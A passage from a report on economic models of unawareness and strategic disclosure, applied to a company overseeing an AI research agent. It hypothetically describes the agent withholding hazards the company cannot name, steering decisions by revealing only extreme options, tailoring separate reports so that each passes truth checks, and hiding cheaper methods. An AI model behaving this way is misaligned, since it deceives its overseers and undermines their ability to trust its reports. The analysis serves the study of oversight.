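Economists usually model knowledge with one fixed set of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event, such as "the compound damages the liver", is the set of states in which it is true. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible.

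In the most common version, a person who does not know an event always knows that she does not know it. This rules out unawareness, so some economists dropped the requirement. In one example without it, there are three states: a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder. If the dog barks, Watson knows that the intruder was human, and if the cat howls, he knows that it was a dog. If he hears nothing, he considers all three states possible, so he does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he still considers possible the state in which the dog barks and he does know it. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder.

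However, Watson is in this condition only when nobody came. In the model, the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is therefore the same set of states as the event "nobody came", which Watson can think about. So in the model he is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular, which makes no sense.

Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They impose three conditions on unawareness:

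- If a person is unaware of an event, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They combine these with necessitation, the standard property that a person knows whatever is true in every state. The contradiction takes four steps. Let F be the event that the company is unaware of the breath hazard, and suppose that F holds.

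1. The company is unaware of F, by the last of the three conditions.
2. So it does not know that it does not know F, by the first condition.
3. But the company never knows F in any state, by the second condition, so "the company does not know F" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the company knows that it does not know F, which contradicts step 2.

Nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Weakening necessitation does not help much. Even if a person only has to know what follows from other things she knows, she will know the statement in step 3 if she knows anything, because it is true in every state and so follows from everything. A person who is unaware of one event therefore knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also assume that someone who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either happens or does not. This requirement seems hard to reject,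 but under it a person who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to these models' use of the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own descriptions. If the company has never thought of the breath hazard, the hazard should be neither true nor false in the states that the company considers, but the usual model does not allow this. The model also treats a statement as nothing more than the set of states in which it is true. "Patients exhale the by-product or they do not" and "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" are both true in every state, so they count as the same statement in the model, and a company that knows the one about rain automatically knows the one about the by-product.

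Some philosophers and economists dispute how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that a single set of states may be inadequate for only one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware person violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the usual model, and he proposes a revised version of it. Dekel and colleagues had already constructed a three-state example without necessitation in which a person is unaware of some events and not others. They rejected it because the person does not know trivial truths about some events they are aware of. Keeping a single set of states requires either accepting something like this or giving up one of the conditions on unawareness. Both sides accept that people can fail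 to think of things, and they disagree about how to represent this.

### A family of state spaces

The most widely used repair among economists gives people different sets of states. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use state spaces ordered from poorer to richer, where a richer space describes the world in a larger vocabulary. Each state in a richer space has one counterpart in every poorer space below it, which is the same description with some of the vocabulary removed. In any state, the states a person considers possible all belong to a single space, which can be poorer than the one that describes her actual situation.

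Suppose that only two questions matter, whether the compound damages the liver and whether it causes the breath hazard. There are then four spaces:

| Space | Its states |
|---|---|
| Liver and breath | Both harms, liver only, breath only, neither |
| Liver | Liver damage, no liver damage |
| Breath | Breath hazard, no breath hazard |
| No vocabulary | One blank state |

The agent reasons in the richest space. The company reasons in the liver space and considers both of its states possible, so it is uncertain about liver damage and knows that it is. It is unaware of the breath hazard because the hazard cannot be expressed in either state. Of the nine states in the table, the breath hazard is true in three, false in three and impossible to express in three. In the usual model, by contrast, an event is false in every state where it is not true.

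This removes the contradiction. The statement "the company does not know that it is unaware of the breath hazard" is still true wherever someone can express it, but nobody can express it in the liver space. The company knows every trivial truth in its own vocabulary, and this statement is not one of them, so step 4 no longer follows. Heifetz and colleagues show that their model satisfies all three conditions on unawareness and the requirement about trivial truths, and that people in it still never know anything false.

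Because people can reason in different spaces, the model can also represent what one person thinks another is unaware of. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with the sale of a firm, and Schipper's survey gives a version with shares worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, and he knows that the buyer is unaware of it. The buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20 a share, and she knows that the owner is unaware of it. At a price of $100, he expects to sell shares worth $80 or $100 and she expects to buy shares worth $100 or $120, so both agree to the sale.

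Standard theorems rule out this kind of trade when there is no unawareness, because each party would ask why the other was willing to trade. With unawareness, each has an innocent explanation: the other has not thought of something. A company could make the same mistake with a research agent. If it believes it understands drug safety better than the agent does, it will attribute a gap in the agent's report to the agent's ignorance and will not look for a gap in its own understanding.

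### Knowing that something is missing

People sometimes know that there are relevant possibilities they have not thought of, without knowing which ones. This is *awareness of unawareness*. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, shows that it is compatible with the condition that nobody ever knows she is unaware of a specific event, because "there is something I am unaware of" does not name the event.

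His example is a German who hears an Inuit speaker say that "today we got muruaneq", a word for a kind of soft, deep snow. If the German knows the word but has not looked out of the window, he is uncertain. He can estimate the chance that muruaneq has fallen, and he knows what he would see if it had. If he has never heard the word and nobody says it, he is unaware, and it does not occur to him that he is missing anything. If he hears the sentence without knowing the word, he is aware of his unawareness. He can tell that the speaker has said something that could be true or false, and he can ask what it means, but he cannot judge how likely it is because he does not know what would make it true.

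Schipper represents a person's suspicion that she is missing an idea by attaching to each state a list of statements that people can refer to, which may include statements they do not understand. Two states can look the same to her except that in one of them the list goes beyond her vocabulary. If she cannot tell which state she is in, she is unsure whether she is missing something. Halpern and Piermont use "shadow propositions", placeholders for ideas a person suspects exist but cannot describe. When she encounters a new idea, she may match it to a placeholder, and she can be unsure which one fits.

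Becoming aware of an idea can change what a person believes about other things, even if the person doesn't learn whether the idea is true. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, someone sees another person act strangely and concludes that the other is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had never considered and realizes that he did not fully understand the situation, so he thinks it more likely that the other person had a good reason. Similarly, a company that becomes aware of the breath hazard might reconsider recommendations it had dismissed as the agent's errors.

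Awareness of unawareness is also a reason to consult experts. Schipper points out that someone can know that an expert is aware of things she is not, and that an expert who is aware of more does not necessarily know more about any particular question. That person might want a generalist to tell her which questions exist and a specialist to answer one of them. A company can know that its research agent is aware of things the company is not. Whether and how much this should lower the company's confidence in the agent's reports depends on whether it can give a weight to possibilities it cannot name.

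### Four findings the company does not have

An unfavorable finding can fail to reach the company in several ways, and skeptical inference does not work equally well against all of them.

| What happened to the finding | Does the company have the idea? | Could it check the finding once shown? | Is skeptical inference available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a known assay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
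| The finding is among too many pages to read | Usually | Yes | Yes, applied to the summary |
| It concerns a hazard the company has never heard of | No, but it would understand in a minute | Yes | Not until someone names the hazard |
| It depends on concepts the company cannot learn in time | No, or only by name | No | Only where outcomes are visible |

When the agent leaves out a standard liver assay, the company is uncertain in the ordinary sense. It knows to ask about the test, so it can estimate how likely the agent is to have run it and discount the compound accordingly. Halpern and Piermont describe how the same omission affects people differently, using the example of restaurants that can choose whether to post their health inspection grades. Someone who knows about the grades can conclude that a restaurant without one in its window probably did badly, but someone who has never heard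 of them concludes nothing.

Suppose the agent leaves nothing out, but the bad liver result is on page 31,000 of 40,000. Schipper gives two similar examples, a buyer who misses an important clause in a long contract and search results too far down the list for anyone to read. He treats both as unawareness, but whether the company is unaware depends on the finding. If the finding concerns the liver, the company is only uncertain, because it knows to look for a liver result. It can ask the agent to put that result on the first page and treat a failure to do so as bad news. Milgrom's buyer, who has time for only some of a salesman's findings, reasons in much the same way. If the buried page is about the breath hazard, the company stays unaware of the hazard until someone reads that page, even though the agent has technically disclosed it.

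If the agent omits the breath hazard altogether, the company cannot make a skeptical inference, even in principle. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2011) gives an example in which one player, Rowena, can either tell the other, Colin, about an action he has not thought of or say nothing. If she says nothing, Colin believes he is in a smaller game that contains neither the action nor Rowena's choice about whether to tell him. He cannot draw a conclusion from her silence because he does not see it as something she chose. The company likewise sees what appears to be a complete report on a drug's known risks.

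If anyone mentioned the hazard, the company would become uncertain about it rather than unaware of it, and could go back to the agent's earlier reports and ask why they did not mention it. One could argue that the company was never strictly unaware. In many of the models, a person who is aware of several basic facts is also aware of every combination of them, and the company knows about breath, by-products and poisoning. Schipper doubts this assumption, since failing to connect one's thoughts seems to be part of unawareness. An analyst who shares his doubt can treat the breath hazard as a basic fact in its own right, as the table of state spaces does.

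The hardest findings are those the company could not understand in time even if the agent reported them. Suppose the agent finds that the compound is safe only while a patient's metabolism stays within a certain regime, which it defines using a hundred quantities it derived from its own data. A specialist might need a year to learn the concept, and the company has a week. The company is unaware of the regime if the agent says nothing, and if the agent reports that the compound has a "regime index" of 7, the company is like the German who has just heard about muruaneq. In the family of state spaces, a person reasons in one space or another, but the model does not include whether moving to a richer space takes a minute or a year.

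The company could still learn something from the index without understanding it. If compounds with a high index have often failed in the past, and the agent gives the index for nine compounds but leaves it out for a tenth, the company has some reason to suspect the tenth. But this works only if failures become visible in time and the index is honest. The company cannot check the index, so it is not hard evidence, and an agent that wanted the tenth compound accepted could report a low one. Getting an AI system to report such facts truthfully in terms that people understand is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

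## What advisors tell a receiver who lacks a relevant concept

A company that has never thought of the breath hazard cannot ask about it, so it will learn of it only if someone brings it up. The research agent may be the only party who knows enough to do so. Whether the agent mentions it depends on what it stands to gain. Economists have studied sellers, contractors and other advisors whose interests are easy to write down, and find that they introduce some new ideas eagerly and never mention others.

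### A second dimension of quality

The simplest case extends the certificate game from the start of this report, in which a seller can prove that a good's quality lies in some range. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) gives quality two dimensions. The first is low (L) or high (H), and the second is 0 or \*. The \* could be an unusual ingredient that improves a good product and spoils a poor one. As before, the seller wants to sell as much as she can and may certify any range that contains the true quality. The buyer's ideal purchase rises from L\* to L0 to H0 to H\*. For illustration, suppose it is 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, respectively.

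A buyer who is aware of both dimensions learns the exact quality, as in the original game. Now suppose that he is aware only of L and H and has never thought of the second dimension. He judges every good as if it were a 0, so he buys 4 units if shown proof of L and 6 if shown proof of H. The seller knows this, and she knows that any certificate that mentions the second dimension will make him aware of it.

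| True quality | A fully aware buyer purchases | An unaware buyer purchases if nobody mentions the second dimension | Does the seller mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L\* | 2 | 4 | No |
| L0 | 4 | 4 | She gains nothing either way |
| H0 | 6 | 6 | She gains nothing either way |
| H\* | 8 | 6 | Yes, and she sells 8 |

The H\* seller explains the second dimension and proves that her good has the \*, which raises her sales from 6 to 8. The L\* seller proves L or says nothing, and sells 4 units to a buyer who would have bought 2 if he had known about the second dimension. Being vague would not help her. A certificate of "L, and either 0 or \*" is true, but it makes the buyer aware of L\*, and a skeptical buyer who is aware of L\* buys 2.

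### Where the unraveling argument stops

With a fully aware buyer, the argument from the original game applies again, this time starting from H\* and continuing down until the L0 seller proves L0 to set herself apart from L\*. Only an L\* seller would then present a certificate that proves L and leaves out the second dimension, so the buyer purchases 2 units.

The unaware buyer is just as skeptical about the dimension he knows. If the seller certifies "L or H", he treats the good as L, since a seller with an H would have proved it. But he does not ask why the seller has not certified a 0, because he takes L to be a complete description of the good and does not know that there is a 0 to certify. The L0 seller also no longer needs to set herself apart from L\*, because the buyer already treats her good as L0.

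Milgrom's shorter proof fails at a different point because it assumes that the receiver's estimates are right on average. If the four qualities are equally common, the unaware buyer purchases 5.5 units on average, but his ideal average is 5. In Dye's model, advisors with no proof lose when others conceal. Here the L\* seller's concealment doesn't hurt other sellers, and the buyer bears the whole loss.

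Which sellers mention the ingredient depends on what the buyer takes for granted. Suppose he had grown up with goods that all contained it, and so judged every good as if it had the \* without thinking about it. He would then buy 2 units on proof of L and 8 on proof of H. The L0 seller would speak up, to sell 4 units instead of 2, and the H0 seller would keep quiet, to sell 8 instead of 6. The breath hazard is a harsher case than either version, because it makes any compound that has it worse, and the company judges all compounds as if none had it. An agent whose compound has the hazard loses by mentioning it, and an agent whose compound is free of it gains nothing, so no agent that only wants its compound accepted has a reason to introduce the idea.

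Heifetz and colleagues solve the game with prudent rationalizability. Each round keeps only the strategies that are best replies to some belief giving positive probability to every strategy the other side has left. Equilibrium fits badly here because in equilibrium each side already knows how the other behaves, and a player cannot have learned that about a dimension he first hears of during the game.

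Invented figures for Halpern and Piermont's restaurant example show how large a patron's error can be. Suppose the health grades A, B, C, D and F are equally common and worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to her. If she has never heard of the grades, she expects the average, 3, and an empty window does not change her belief. Restaurants with a D or an F therefore gain by not posting their grades, and she overestimates an F restaurant by two grades. She is not being careless, because an empty window looks normal to her.

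### A laboratory test

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the prediction with people. In each round, a computer paired a seller with a buyer. The good had quality 2 or 3, only the seller knew which, and she could send any message that did not exclude the truth. The buyer then purchased between one and four units. Participants played 15 rounds to get used to the game, changing roles and partners at random. In the 16th round, the good also had a feature, either a or b. Feature a was valuable if the quality was 3 and harmful if it was 2, so the buyer's ideal purchase was one unit for (2, a), two for (2, b), three for (3, b) and four for (3, a). This reproduces the order L\*, L0, H0, H\*.

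In the control treatment, both players learned about the feature before the seller chose her message. In the unawareness treatment, the buyer learned about it only if the seller mentioned it.

The detailed figures for the American sample come from a preliminary draft, Li and Schipper (2017). It covers 378 participants recruited on campus at the University of California, Davis, with 192 in the control treatment and 186 in the other. Sellers earned $4 for each unit sold. In case (2, a), the counterpart of L\*, if the seller proves quality 2 and doesn't mention the feature, an unaware buyer should buy two units. The seller then earns $8 instead of $4, and the buyer earns $8 instead of the $14 he would have earned by buying one unit.

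When the computer drew (2, a), full unraveling occurred in 15 of 35 pairs (43%) in the control treatment and 5 of 23 (22%) in the unawareness treatment. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. If the treatments had no effect, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about 8% of the time. Li and Schipper called the difference marginally significant and said they needed more data.

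Both percentages are also far from the theory's predictions. In the control treatment, unraveling should always have occurred. Any truthful message about the worst combination has to leave that combination possible, so a fully skeptical buyer purchases one unit whatever the seller writes. The 20 failures were therefore due to buyers who purchased too much, which fits the other experiments in which receivers correct for selection but not enough. The theory predicts no unraveling in the unawareness treatment, because it requires a seller to mention a feature that loses her a sale, but five sellers did so and met a buyer who responded correctly.

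The 2025 version of the study adds two samples from China, which played for yuan. The screens in *Online Appendix for “Disclosure under Unawareness”* (Li and Schipper, 2025) show that sellers in the unawareness treatment there read that the buyer "has no idea about the possible special feature" and could choose whether to mention it. The second Chinese sample also saw extra reminders that messages had to contain the true quality, perhaps to prevent misunderstandings. Li and Schipper conclude that their findings are consistent with the theory, since information unraveled with aware buyers and not with unaware ones. However, they add a caveat that removes much of this support: on closer examination, the result came from buyers who became confused when sellers naively raised the second dimension.

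In the theory, unraveling fails because sellers with bad news don't tell the buyer about the relevant feature. A good part of the failure in the laboratory came instead from sellers who mentioned the feature, against their own interest, to buyers who then purchased the wrong amount. So the experiment supports the predicted outcome but gives much less support to the predicted reason for it. It also suggests two possibilities missing from the theory, that some advisors volunteer a damaging idea because they have not thought through the consequences, and that a receiver who meets a new idea in the middle of a transaction may handle it badly. An idea that fits on one screen, with a payoff table, is about as easy as a new idea can be, so a company hearing for the first time about a hazard in patients' breath might do worse.

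### Contractors who explain that work can cost more

The H\* seller introduces an idea because it describes a strength of her product. An advisor can also gain from an idea that seems to describe a weakness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a government or a homeowner hiring a contractor. Only the contractor knows his cost per unit. The buyer offers a menu of contracts, each pairing a quantity with a payment, and he picks one or walks away. Standard theory assumes that she can list every cost he might have. In this model, some possible costs have never occurred to her, and he can point them out before she writes the menu.

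An example shows what the contractor gains or loses. Suppose the possible costs are 1, 2 and 3 per unit, q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer, and she treats all the costs she has in mind as equally likely. A contractor with a low cost can pose as one with a higher cost. If the menu offers 7 units for 14 to a contractor with cost 2, a contractor with cost 1 can sign that contract and make a profit of 7. To get him to choose the larger contract she intends for him, she has to let him make the same profit on it. Economists call this an information rent. She limits it by ordering less from high-cost contractors than she otherwise would, which makes posing as one less profitable. The best menus are as follows.

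| Costs the buyer has in mind | Her menu | Profit with cost 1 | Profit with cost 2 | Profit with cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 units for 16, or 7 for 14 | 7 | 0 | Rejects both contracts |
| 2 and 3 | 8 units for 22, or 6 for 18 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 units for 21, 7 for 19, or 5 for 15 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose first that the buyer is unaware of the highest cost. A contractor with cost 3 finds nothing acceptable on the menu, since even the smaller contract would cost him 21 and pay 14. He gets work only if he tells her that costs can be as high as his. (In the table he then breaks even. Francetich and Schipper use whole-number payments and costs slightly below whole numbers, so in their model he earns a little.) The other two contractors also want to tell her. Once she has cost 3 in mind, she has to leave them more profit because they could pose as cost-3 contractors,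 and their profits rise from 7 to 12 and from 0 to 5. Francetich and Schipper's intuition is that the original two look better next to an even more expensive contractor.

Now suppose she is unaware of the lowest cost. A contractor with cost 1 signs the contract for cost 2 and earns 14. If he told her that costs can be as low as 1, she would offer a menu that left him only 12. The cost-2 contractor's earnings would fall from 6 to 5, and the cost-3 contractor would gain nothing, so nobody tells her. She can't infer the lower cost from the contractor's behavior either, because he signs the same contract as a cost-2 contractor and delivers the same 8 units.

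Francetich and Schipper prove that this asymmetry holds throughout their model. When the buyer is unaware only of higher costs, all the contractors with those costs want to tell her, and when she is unaware only of lower costs, nobody does. With three possible costs, the contractors she already has in mind also want her to hear about the highest one. With more than three, some of them may not. Hearing about expensive contractors may lead the buyer to expect one and write a menu with no contract designed for a particular low-cost contractor. He then has to take a contract designed for somebody else, which can be worse for him than the one he would have signed if he had kept quiet.

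A research agent that wants a large budget has incentives much like the contractor's. It would tell the company about obstacles the company had not imagined, all of which might be real. If it had found a method that made the work far cheaper, it would not mention it and would spend the whole budget.

### How the receiver reacts to a new idea

The advisor has to predict how the receiver will respond to a new idea, which can provoke responses that a fact about a familiar subject would not. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) distinguishes ordinary evidence, which rules out values along a dimension the receiver already has in mind, from raising awareness, which adds a dimension. The receiver then has to form some belief about where the product stands on that dimension. A seller does best to reveal everything if the bidders already have all the relevant characteristics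 in mind. If some characteristics are new to them, the seller has to weigh how raising those characteristics would affect the highest bidder's valuation against the rents that come from the bidders' unawareness, so full disclosure may not be best.

Economists often assume that the receiver makes room for the new possibility without changing the relative odds of the old ones, a rule they call *reverse Bayesianism*. A company that thought kidney damage twice as likely as liver damage would still think so after learning of the breath hazard. The buyer in the procurement example follows this rule. She still considers costs 1 and 2 equally likely after learning that cost 3 is possible, so she keeps ordering 9 units from a cost-1 contractor and 7 from a cost-2 contractor.

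Halpern and Piermont reject the rule for many situations, because becoming aware of one possibility can change what a person believes about others. Francetich and Schipper accept part of this point. The buyer in their model also asks why the contractor chose to tell her, rules out the costs at which he would not have benefited from telling her, and applies the rule only to the costs that remain. In the three-cost example, all the contractors want to tell her, so she learns nothing about a contractor's cost from his choice to do so.

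The receiver may also misread the new idea. Halpern and Piermont show that a restaurant owner may hide a B, although a B is better than average, if he expects patrons who have never heard of health grades to read a posted grade as a pass or a fail. With the grade values used earlier, a patron who understood the whole scale would raise her estimate from 3 to 4 on seeing a B, but one who took anything below an A as a fail would lower it. The owner may therefore hide good news without wanting to deceive anyone. An agent with a favorable but unfamiliar finding could face the same choice if it expected the unfamiliar part to alarm the company.

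### Mentioning the largest project and leaving out the best one

Advisors often propose options as well as report facts, and the receiver may not know which options exist. Auster and Pavoni (2024) study this in a model of delegation, where a principal decides which actions an agent may choose from. The agent knows more than the principal about which actions are available and how well they perform. According to Francetich and Schipper, the agent "only reveals extreme actions".

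A small example with invented figures shows how this can be beneficial. There are four research programs, of sizes 2, 4, 8 and 10, so different in design that the company could not think of any one of them from knowing the others. Depending on facts only the agent will learn, the best program for the company is size 2 or size 8, each with probability one half. The agent always prefers a program 2 units larger than the company does. At first the company knows of only the smallest program.

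If the agent described all four programs, the company would allow only sizes 2 and 8. The agent would then pick whichever was closer to its own preference, which is also the one the company wants. Instead, the agent describes only the program of size 10. The company now allows sizes 2 and 10, because refusing the larger one would leave it with size 2 when it needs 8. The agent chooses 2 when the company needs 2 and 10 when the company needs 8, and in the second case the agent gets exactly what it wants. The company has chosen sensibly among the options it has heard of, but it would have to know about the program of size 8 to see that the agent had steered it.

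Francetich and Schipper also describe related work by Lei and Zhao (2021), in which the agent reveals only some of the contingencies that the principal has not thought of. A principal who is unaware of more contingencies leaves the agent a large set of projects to choose from. Her ignorance does not make her cautious, because she has no idea what could go wrong.

The party aware of more possibilities may also be the one who writes the contract. Filiz-Ozbay (2012) considers an insurer who has thought of contingencies that the customer has not, and who has an incentive to mention only some of them in the policy. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) consider an employer who knows of actions that an employee has not thought of. Telling him about them might improve his work, but she would also have to pay him enough to choose the action she wants over the others he now knows about, so she may prefer not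 to tell him.

### Harmful ingredients and targeted messages

Product safety comes closest to the breath hazard. *Worried about Adverse Product Effects?* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2010) compares consumers who are uncertain whether a product harms them with consumers who haven't thought of the possibility, both facing a single seller. It finds that total surplus may be larger when consumers are unaware. For example, suppose a product costs 5 to make and is worth 10 if it is clean, 8 if it contains a trace of some substance and 2 if it contains a lot. Customers who worry about the substance and hear nothing assume the worst and refuse to pay more than 2. If the product contains only a trace, they miss out on something worth 3 more than it costs to make. Unaware customers buy it, but they also buy it when it contains a lot and is worth less than it costs to make. Whether unawareness increases total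 surplus therefore depends on how often the harm is serious.

In the later, 2016 version of their paper, Li, Peitz and Zhao consider firms that can target messages at particular consumers. They find that more precise targeting leads to more disclosure because it helps the firm avoid informing unaware consumers. In the example of the product that contains a trace, suppose the firm can charge each group of customers what they think the product is worth.

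| Share of customers who worry about the substance | Average price if the firm is silent | If it informs everyone | If it informs only those who worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 9 |

When 10% of customers are worried, a firm that can only broadcast stays silent, because telling everyone would lower the price that the other 90% pay from 10 to 8. A firm that can target reassures only the worried customers, so disclosure increases but the other 90% still pay 10 for a product worth 8. When half of the customers are worried, a firm that has to broadcast informs everyone, including the half who were unaware of the substance. If the firm can target, the unaware half never learn about it. In this example, targeting therefore helps the customers who already knew what to ask, and either doesn't help the others or makes them worse off. Li and colleagues suggest that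 a regulator may want to make disclosure mandatory in such a market.

A research agent that writes a separate report for each reader could choose precisely what to tell each one. If a toxicologist at the company asked about breath, the agent could answer truthfully and in detail, and leave the subject out of the board's summary. Both documents would pass a check for false statements. The company could reduce this risk by sending every answer to every reader, which would turn targeted messages into broadcasts.

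### New ideas arrive when they help the advisor

In all of these models, a self-interested advisor who has worked out the consequences introduces a new concept when doing so helps the advisor, and otherwise withholds it. The concept need not make the advisor's own offer look good. The contractor talks about high costs, and an agent recommending one compound might mention a hazard that a competing compound has and that the company had never imagined. Such ideas can be true and useful. But even if a company received dozens of new ideas from its agent and confirmed them all, it couldn't conclude that the agent had kept nothing back, because it would have seen only the ideas the agent had a reason to share.

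The models mostly describe a single deal, but in a long relationship an advisor may withhold even good news. In the example with L, H, 0 and \*, the H\* seller gains 2 units by mentioning the second dimension. The buyer then keeps that dimension in mind, so if she sells him more products, she loses 2 units on each later L\* product and gains 2 on each later H\* product. The long-run result depends on which is more common. If 40% of her products are L\* and 10% are H\*, she loses an average of 0.6 units per later product, which cancels the gain from the first sale within four products. A patient seller with those odds never mentions the dimension. The same calculation would lead an agent that expects to submit hundreds of compounds to keep quiet about a kind of hazard that most of them have, even when the current compound is free of it.

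An advisor stays silent because of what it earns, so the receiver can try to change those earnings. Francetich and Schipper describe a mechanism by Piermont (2024) in which a decision maker pays an expert to reveal new aspects of a problem over several rounds. In each round the expert decides whether to raise another contingency, which the decision maker can take into account when she proposes the next contract. They also describe a procurement proposal by Herweg and Schmidt (2020) for cases where the seller may have noticed design flaws that the buyer has not. It uses a neutral arbitrator and a two-stage procedure, and no one has to describe the possible flaws in advance. A receiver would set up either arrangement only if she suspected that she was missing something.

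The arbitrator also has to be able to verify a flaw afterwards, and Francetich and Schipper object that the parties often disagree at that stage in real procurement. This might not matter much for the breath hazard, because a laboratory can test patients' breath once someone suggests it. It would matter for a finding like the metabolic regime, which takes a specialist a year to understand, because the company could not easily tell whether the agent had reported a real flaw or invented an impressive one to collect the payment.

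## Whether general suspicion can replace specific suspicion

The unaware buyers in these models think they have the whole picture, which is why a seller can exploit them. A company that hires a research agent because it is better than the company's own scientists does not assume this. It expects the agent to find hazards that nobody at the company has thought of, and it knows that the agent may withhold some of them. It could therefore distrust every recommendation to some degree, because something it cannot name might be wrong, without ever thinking of patients' breath. If this protected the company as well as skeptical inference does, unawareness would only be a problem for receivers who believe they have thought of everything.

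The case for general suspicion has four premises:

1. The company knows that there are relevant facts it cannot name.
2. It can put a probability on one of these facts being serious enough to reverse the agent's advice.
3. It can judge how likely the agent is to mention such a fact.
4. If it lowers its confidence accordingly, it is as well protected as a receiver who can name what is missing.

The company can hardly deny that it is missing something. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) builds a theory of contracts on parties who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". The two probabilities are harder to obtain, but the fourth premise is false even if the company has both.

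### What silence shows about an unnamed fact

Call a fact *reversing* if the company would reject the compound on learning it. Let q be the probability that the compound has a reversing fact the company cannot name, and let h be the probability that the agent would volunteer this fact if it existed. (An agent can fail to volunteer a fact because it is hiding it or because it never found it, and h covers both.) Assume that the agent never invents reversing facts. It is then silent either because a reversing fact exists and it has not mentioned it, which has probability q(1 − h), or because there is no such fact, which has probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reversing fact after silence is

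q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + 1 − q]

Suppose the company gains 1 by approving a good compound, loses 10 by approving one with a reversing fact, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting a compound. With q = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Chance h that the agent would volunteer the fact | Chance of a reversing fact after silence | Average result per compound if the company approves whenever the agent is silent |
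|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Following the agent's advice is worthwhile for the company only if h is above 0.6. This threshold rises with q, from 0.1 when q is 0.1 to 0.9 when q is 0.5. If q is below 1 in 11, the company should approve even if it is sure that the agent would never volunteer anything.

Under the formula, the chance of a reversing fact after silence is never higher than q, unlike in the earlier cases where silence worked against the advisor. When h is 0, silence leaves the company's estimate unchanged, and otherwise it is mildly reassuring. For the company that had thought of the breath hazard, silence raised the estimate tenfold, because an agent with a clean test would have shown it. A company that cannot name the hazard does not know which clean result to expect, so its suspicion consists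 entirely of q, which it held before the agent reported anything.

This limits what general suspicion can achieve. Suppose that the agent never volunteers reversing facts. A trusting company approves every compound and loses 1.2 on average. A generally suspicious company works out that approving compounds loses money on average, so it rejects them all and ends up with 0, the same as if it had not hired the agent. A company that could name the hazard and test for it cheaply would reject the one compound in five that has it, approve the rest and gain 0.8.

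General suspicion is more useful when the company can vary the stakes. With q = 0.2 and a completely unforthcoming agent, approval still has a positive expected payoff if the gain from a good compound is more than 2.5, or if the loss from a reversing fact is less than 4. So the company could reasonably take the agent's advice on a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, or begin with a small trial that limits the damage. This is ordinary caution about an unreliable source and requires no inference from what the source leaves out.

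The company can also look for the missing fact on its own, as the buyer does in Tirole's model. A buyer and a seller know of one design for a product. With probability ρ, a better design exists that neither of them can yet describe. If it exists, a buyer who puts effort into looking for it finds it with probability b. If he has looked and found nothing, the formula above gives the chance that he is about to order the wrong design, with ρ in place of q and b in place of h.

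The company can make up for some of what the agent withholds by searching for itself. If q is 0.2 and the agent would volunteer half of all reversing facts, approval is worthwhile once the company can find more than one in five of the rest. But the company hired the agent to find things its own scientists would miss, and those are the facts their search is least likely to turn up.

### Nobody can certify that there is nothing more

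In the unraveling argument, skepticism corrects the receiver's estimate and drives good advisors to prove their quality. General suspicion can do the first if q and h are right, but not the second.

To escape general suspicion, an agent with a good compound would have to prove that no further relevant fact exists. It can prove that the compound passed every test in the report, but not that no other test is worth running. Milgrom's buyer could in effect verify that he had heard everything, but the company cannot. Even an honest agent that opened all its records would only prove that it had found nothing more, and the company would have to understand the records to be sure of that. Honest and dishonest agents therefore both end their reports by saying that they have nothing to add, and if the company discounts that statement, it penalizes both equally.

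The penalty also does not raise h. An agent that wants its compound accepted gets a discounted response if it withholds a reversing fact and a rejection if it discloses the fact, so it gains nothing by disclosing. Tirole points to another obstacle to disclosure. Describing the better design gives it away, so a party cannot charge for having thought of it, and the seller in his model may prefer to say nothing and charge for the correction after delivery.

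*Strategic Mis-Selling and Pre-Contractual Cognition* (Zhao, 2008) builds on Tirole to study a seller who may know that the standard product does not suit the buyer. If the two deal only once, no equilibrium exists in which the seller always tells the truth. When mis-selling is not very serious and costs the seller little afterwards, every seller says the standard product is suitable, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim. Otherwise the seller randomizes, and the buyer learns something but not everything. The buyer can put effort into thinking before he signs, so his trouble does not come from naivety.

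An agent could offer a partial certificate by volunteering clean results on hazards the company has never heard of. A company that knows there are hazards it is unaware of would value these results, so here general suspicion improves on plain unawareness, under which an agent gained nothing by mentioning a clean breath test. But an agent whose compound fails on breath could instead report clean results on five other unfamiliar hazards. If the company knew there were exactly six, it would notice that one was missing, and unraveling would start again even though the company could not name the missing hazard. Without that number, the company again faces an unknown total of facts, and it is harder to estimate how many kinds of hazard it has never encountered than to estimate the number of assays.

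### Assuming the worst

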